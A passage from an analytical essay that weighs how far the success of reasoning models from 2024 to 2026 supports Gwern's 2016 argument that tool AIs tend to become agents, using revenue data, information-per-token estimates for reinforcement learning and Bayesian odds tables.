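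OpenRouter's users are also an unusual group. They want to choose among more than 300 models, and many are programmers who compare prices. The data exclude ChatGPT use and companies' direct purchases from Anthropic or OpenAI. The most prominent uses are coding and creative role-playing, and thinking is likely to help a good deal with coding but much less with role-playing. Almost none of ChatGPT's free users chose a reasoning model before ChatGPT introduced its router. Any estimate of how much the public wants reasoning models therefore depends heavily on which group is counted.

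Nor can this traffic show how customers responded to adaptive thinking, because the data end before Anthropic released its 4.6 models.

### Why revenue can't settle it

Even if customers are spending more on models that manage their own thinking, that ability may not be what they are paying for, because developers change many things at once. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it advertised advances in reasoning, coding and agent work in a single model. A company that upgraded and was pleased with the result could not tell which of these advances it was paying for. Lower prices and better pretraining also bring in customers, and would have done so without reasoning models.

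OpenAI's subscription plans show what the company thinks people will pay extra for. In October 2026, free users and Go subscribers got only the Think button. The Plus plan, at $20 a month, added the Medium and High levels, and Extra High required a Pro or Business plan. OpenAI therefore charges for higher levels of thinking that the user selects, which is closer to selling computation by quantity than to selling a model's judgement about how much to use.

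The most expensive plans instead emphasise how much work agents can do and how fast. OpenAI introduced the $100 Pro plan in April 2026 and described it as built for long, intensive sessions with Codex, its coding agent. The $500 plan that followed in September offers the largest allowance of any Pro plan and a faster version of GPT-6 Astra, for use in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent that produces finished documents and spreadsheets. The same month, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that pursue a goal between conversations. All this fits the prediction from Gwern's economic argument, since people are paying to have work done and to have it done quickly. Codex customers may well benefit from a model that knows when to check its work, but OpenAI doesn't charge separately for that ability.

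Revenue is also flawed as evidence because developers earn more when a model thinks more. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 questions a month, 200 of them hard, to a model priced at $10 per million output tokens. A direct answer takes 500 tokens, and an answer with thinking takes 5,000.

| How the model answers | Output tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Never thinks | 0.5 million | $5 |
| Always thinks | 5 million | $50 |
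| Thinks only on the 200 hard questions | 1.4 million | $14 |

If the easy questions don't benefit from thinking, the customer gets equally good answers in the last two rows, but the developer earns less than a third as much from the model that chooses well when to think. So a developer can earn more because its models overthink, and its revenue can fall when they learn not to, unless the lower bill persuades customers to send more questions. A rise from $5 to $50 shows that the customer thinks the answers are worth ten times as much, but it doesn't show who should decide when to think.

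The cleanest comparison would offer customers the same model at the same price per token, let them either set the length of thinking or leave it to the model, and record which option they keep using. Anthropic came close to running this comparison with the 4.6 models, which accept both modes. However, its documentation doesn't include figures for how many customers used each. The notice that budgets set by customers would soon stop working would also have biased the result, since it gave programmers good reason to switch even if they preferred to set the budget themselves.

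## How far success in 2024 to 2026 supports a prediction from 2016

Sales figures don't show why customers buy reasoning models, but Gwern's supporters can argue more simply that the essay forecast in 2016 that systems controlling their own computation would win, and that eight years later they did. How much credit the essay deserves for this depends on what other people expected. If one doctor blames a patient's fever on a virus and another blames bacteria, but both expect it to rise overnight, a higher temperature in the morning won't help decide between the two diagnoses.

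Many people who never accepted Gwern's argument also expected AI to improve as it used more computation. Reasoning models use far more computation per answer than earlier chat models, so those people expected them to do well too. How much credit the essay deserves also depends on what it contained in 2016, because Gwern has revised it since.

### What the essay contained in 2016

The essay is listed in *Bibliography*, a page on Gwern's website that collects the links from the site's 2016 newsletter. This is imperfect evidence of the essay's date, because Gwern also revised the newsletter, which now cites papers from 2019 and 2020. A forum user who checked an old copy of the essay found that it already had its present title in August 2017.

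Much of the current text of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* was written after 2016. It mentions GPT-4 and cites work from as late as 2022. Of the 19 studies of adaptive computation it cites, 15 appeared after 2016. Gwern therefore made the claim about adaptive computation when only a few such studies existed, and collected most of the evidence later.

The main forecasts do seem to have been in the essay early on. In an online discussion soon after it appeared, a reader quoted the passage forecasting image networks with adaptive computation, and the quotation matches the current text except for one parenthesis. Gwern mentioned the superset proof in the same discussion. The remark that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch is harder to date. Its date matters because the remark is the essay's best defence against objections based on what happened in later years.

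Gwern was also extending a trend that was already visible. *2016 News*, Gwern's review of the year, noted that it was "increasingly common to use RL methods to control memory or network components". It also described an inherent pressure towards large, growing networks that learn many tasks at once, which is close to what later happened with language models but has little to do with agency. Both observations are to Gwern's credit as a forecaster, but only the one about control supports the essay's argument.

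### What critics expected

Karnofsky had forecast the opposite in 2012, when he wrote that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broadly human abilities.

In the early discussion of the essay, one critic argued that learning would remain a batch process, which developers complete on a large dataset before releasing a product. The largest public datasets for machine translation then held two or three million sentences, and Google's own were hundreds of times larger. A translation app on one person's phone would never see that much text, so learning from its own experience would add little. Batch training also lets engineers test each release before anyone uses it. Gwern replied that RL can also run on stored data, and that choosing data matters most for very large datasets, because processing everything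 in them is impractical.

R1 partly supports both views. DeepSeek trained it in advance and released a fixed model, as the critic expected, so it doesn't learn from its conversations with users. But the model generated the data for its RL stages during training, and its attempts in later rounds depended on what it had learned in earlier ones.

A later critic expected predictors and agents to specialise rather than compete. The critic thought that agents are useful and developers will build them, but that predicting static data is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. The critic compared the resulting model to a forklift, with a light adapter on top that makes it useful as a chatbot. By the critic's estimate, the predictor accounted for 99.9% of the training computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

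R1 is also consistent with the forklift account, in which developers first train a large predictor and then add a small amount of RL. DeepSeek built R1 this way.

### The years when plain prediction won

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling. Much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pretraining by a factor of about a million. The models learned mainly by predicting the next token, and they gained new abilities as OpenAI did much the same training on a larger scale.

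For five years, more data and bigger networks helped enormously. Developers also filtered their data, but they gained far more from scale than Gwern's essay would lead a reader to expect. Gwern wrote that "You need the right data, not more data", and that gathering more data for a tool trained on a fixed dataset "probably won't help that much" because the new data will resemble the old.

Learned stopping did not take over either. GPT-3, for example, had no halting unit like the one Graves built. The essay also forecasts that networks designed by RL agents will beat handmade ones, but people designed the Transformer, the type of network used in the GPT models. The forecast that networks with attention would beat networks without it did come true, since the Transformer relies on attention throughout. But translation systems were already using attention before 2016, so this was one of the safer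 forecasts.

This mixed record makes the later success weaker evidence for the essay's argument. The essay describes five levels at which a system could make useful choices. Suppose each level had an independent 30% chance of producing a major success by 2026, even if the general argument were wrong. The chance of at least one success would then be $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%. Counting the success of reasoning models while leaving out architecture search therefore overstates the support for the argument.

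In reply to a 2023 forum question, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one person credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was winning in the end. They argued that people were rushing to turn these models into agents because agents are economically valuable. So people already saw movement towards agents before models had learned to manage long chains of thought, and this supported the economic argument more than the argument about intelligence.

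### Prediction first, reinforcement learning second

Gwern's defenders can answer that the essay never recommended starting with RL. Gwern argues that RL is bad for learning something complex from scratch but comparatively good for learning to control it. A developer who accepted this would first use prediction to build a capable network, then use RL to teach the network to manage itself. On this reading, the years of scaling produced a system that RL could then be used to control.

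The essay's example of AlphaGo follows the same order, since AlphaGo learned to predict the moves in human games of Go before it improved by playing itself. This makes the defence more credible even if Gwern added the remark about RL later. It isn't clear, though, that Gwern expected prediction to stay so important. In the review of 2016, Gwern presumed that a stronger version of AlphaGo, which won 60 online games without a loss, had learned purely from self-play.

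The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post helps explain why the order works. It compares how much a model can learn from each token, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model late in pretraining can already predict most of that information, so each token teaches it roughly 3 bits.

In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets at most one bit for a whole attempt. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

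$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.47 when it succeeds a tenth of the time, and about 0.08 when it succeeds 99% of the time. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the gap is about a hundred times wider.

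R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits through the accuracy reward. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model supplied about 44 trillion bits. RL can hardly have taught R1-Zero most of the mathematics it knows, but it could have taught the model to check its work more often, which may take far less information.

The post notes that these are upper limits and may mean less than they seem to. A reward that scores partial success carries more than one bit, and learning whether a solution worked may be more useful than learning the exact words of a careless comment on a website. The post also suggests that RL may make models very good at the tasks developers train them on, without the broad improvement that pretraining brought. If so, Gwern would be right about control but too optimistic about how widely the gains spread.

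However, once Gwern's supporters say that prediction supplies the knowledge and RL supplies the control, their account of R1 is hard to tell apart from the forklift account. The two accounts still differ on whether the control is a minor adapter or the reason the system is good, and the order of training doesn't show which is right.

### The share of training spent on reinforcement learning

Developers' spending does not settle the question. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL phase cost $1 million, which is about 3% of the total if a leading laboratory spends $30 million on pretraining. With DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000, the share is about 1%. Both percentages combine DeepSeek's RL with other companies' pretraining, so they show only that RL was a small part of the cost.

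Epoch AI expected laboratories to increase their RL budgets by another few orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase would raise R1's RL cost from $1 million to $100 million, more than the tens of millions Epoch AI gives for pretraining. The forecast seems right in direction. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GPT-4.5 used about ten times more pretraining than GPT-4 and OpenAI then quietly retired it, while developers turned to large amounts of RL for models such as o3 and GPT-5. RL's share of the cost has probably grown, but by an unknown amount, because the Initiative's post doesn't include an estimate of it.

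Even an exact figure for RL's share of training compute would be ambiguous, because a stage that uses little compute can still be essential. We would expect a small RL stage to bring a large gain if the base model already had the skill, but also if learning to control a skill takes much less compute than acquiring it. A large and growing share would be more informative if performance kept rising on problems that the base model never solves, because drawing out existing skill would then be a poor explanation.

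### What the evidence does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much an observation should change someone's mind. Let $G$ be Gwern's argument about intelligence, and let $C$ be the rival theory that performance follows the amount of computation, in training and in answering, whoever allocates it. If $E$ is an observation, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid C)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(C)}.$$

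The odds of one theory against the other after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under the first theory to its probability under the second. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the calculation considers only these two theories.

Suppose the success of reasoning models had a probability of 0.8 under Gwern's argument and 0.6 under the computation theory. A person who had thought the two theories equally likely should then raise the probability of Gwern's from 0.5 to $0.8/(0.8+0.6)$, or about 0.57. The correct forecast adds little support for Gwern's theory because success was also likely under the computation theory.

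The last column of the table starts from even odds each time.

| Observation | Probability under Gwern's argument | Probability under the computation theory | Gwern's argument moves from 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that think at length beat models that don't | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| From 2018 to 2023 the largest gains come from scaling text prediction | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| At equal cost, a model that chooses how long to think beats one trained to think for a fixed length | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
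| At equal cost, it does no better | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

Anyone who counts the success of 2024 to 2026 should also count the scaling years. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4 to 7, so the probability of Gwern's argument ends at 0.36, lower than it started. The defence that prediction must come first would raise the 0.3 in the second row. If that figure rises to 0.5, the probability ends at 0.49. A supporter can use the higher figure only if the argument implied that order before the scaling happened, so the date of the remark about RL matters.

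Counting every successful reasoning model separately would overstate the evidence. Four successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 3, would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.76, but only if the successes were independent under each theory. They are not independent, because o1, R1, o3 and their competitors share much of their method. Once o1 had worked, later successes were likely under both theories, so they add very little evidence.

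The comparison at equal compute is valuable because the theories predict different results. A clear win for the model that chooses its thinking time would count strongly against the computation theory and, combined with the success of reasoning models, would raise the probability of Gwern's argument from 0.50 to 0.90. A tie would count almost as strongly against Gwern's argument. Ning and colleagues came closest to running this test, with a very small model, but they didn't train a fixed-length version that used as little compute as the model that chose its thinking time. A result from a leading model would deserve more weight.

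Another rival explanation is that the gains come from training on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI expects RL to work best on tasks whose answers a program can easily check, such as mathematics and coding. It guessed that there was about a three-in-five chance of AI proving theorems better than the top human mathematicians by the end of 2027, and expected reliable agents that operate a computer to arrive significantly later than good reasoning models. If easy checking explains the gains, they should shrink on tasks where judging success takes a lot of time or resources, such as video editing. If control over computation explains them, a model trained on mathematics should also divide its computation better on tasks with no automatic check, which researchers could measure directly.

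### Whether the prediction could have failed

The essay's superset proof is a matter of logic, so no experiment can contradict it. Its other claims have no deadline, and some are so qualified that it's hard to see what would contradict them. One claim is that the best tool will be "equal to or worse than" the best agent. Agents may need more data and computation to train, but the gap in their favour "probably grows" with better hardware and harder tasks, so a supporter can always blame a disappointing decade on inadequate hardware. Regulation or fear may stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

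The prediction is also harder to test if its terms are defined broadly. Gwern is willing to count even Google Maps as an agent, and in a passage written after GPT-3 remarks on how well that model could imitate agents merely by predicting text, adding that "imitation learning is (batch) reinforcement learning too!" This is true in a technical sense. But if predicting text counts as RL, then the years of scaling up language models support the essay as much as the years since, and it's hard to think of a successful language model that wouldn't support it.

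The four claims at the beginning are narrower, and each could have failed. The table lists some outcomes that would have counted against them.

| Outcome that would count against the prediction | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| RL helps language models no more than asking them to think for longer | The reverse. Prompting GPT-4 to think for longer soon stopped helping, and RL made long chains of thought useful |
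| RL doesn't change how models divide their effort between easy and hard questions | Xu and colleagues found that it did, in small models |
| At equal cost, a fixed length of thinking does as well as a chosen one | Nobody has run a clean test on a leading model |
| Tools don't improve answers, so developers leave them out of reasoning models | Developers added them widely, although agents that finish jobs also sell well |
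| Given the choice, customers prefer answers that take less thought | OpenAI withdrew its router from free users, partly for this reason and probably partly to save money |

The outcomes in the first two rows were real possibilities. Epoch AI says that attempts to improve reasoning in language models with Monte Carlo tree search, the search method AlphaGo used, had only modest success. Before o1, it was also unclear whether RL would work as well on language as it had on games. Gwern's essay lists language tasks such as translation, summarisation and writing programs among the tasks RL can improve, so he made a prediction there that could have been wrong, and it was right.

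But an opponent could also have been right about the first row by believing only that RL is good at raising whatever score developers reward, or that base models had hidden skills to draw out. The third row is the only one that could count against Gwern's argument without counting against its rivals, and it has the least evidence.
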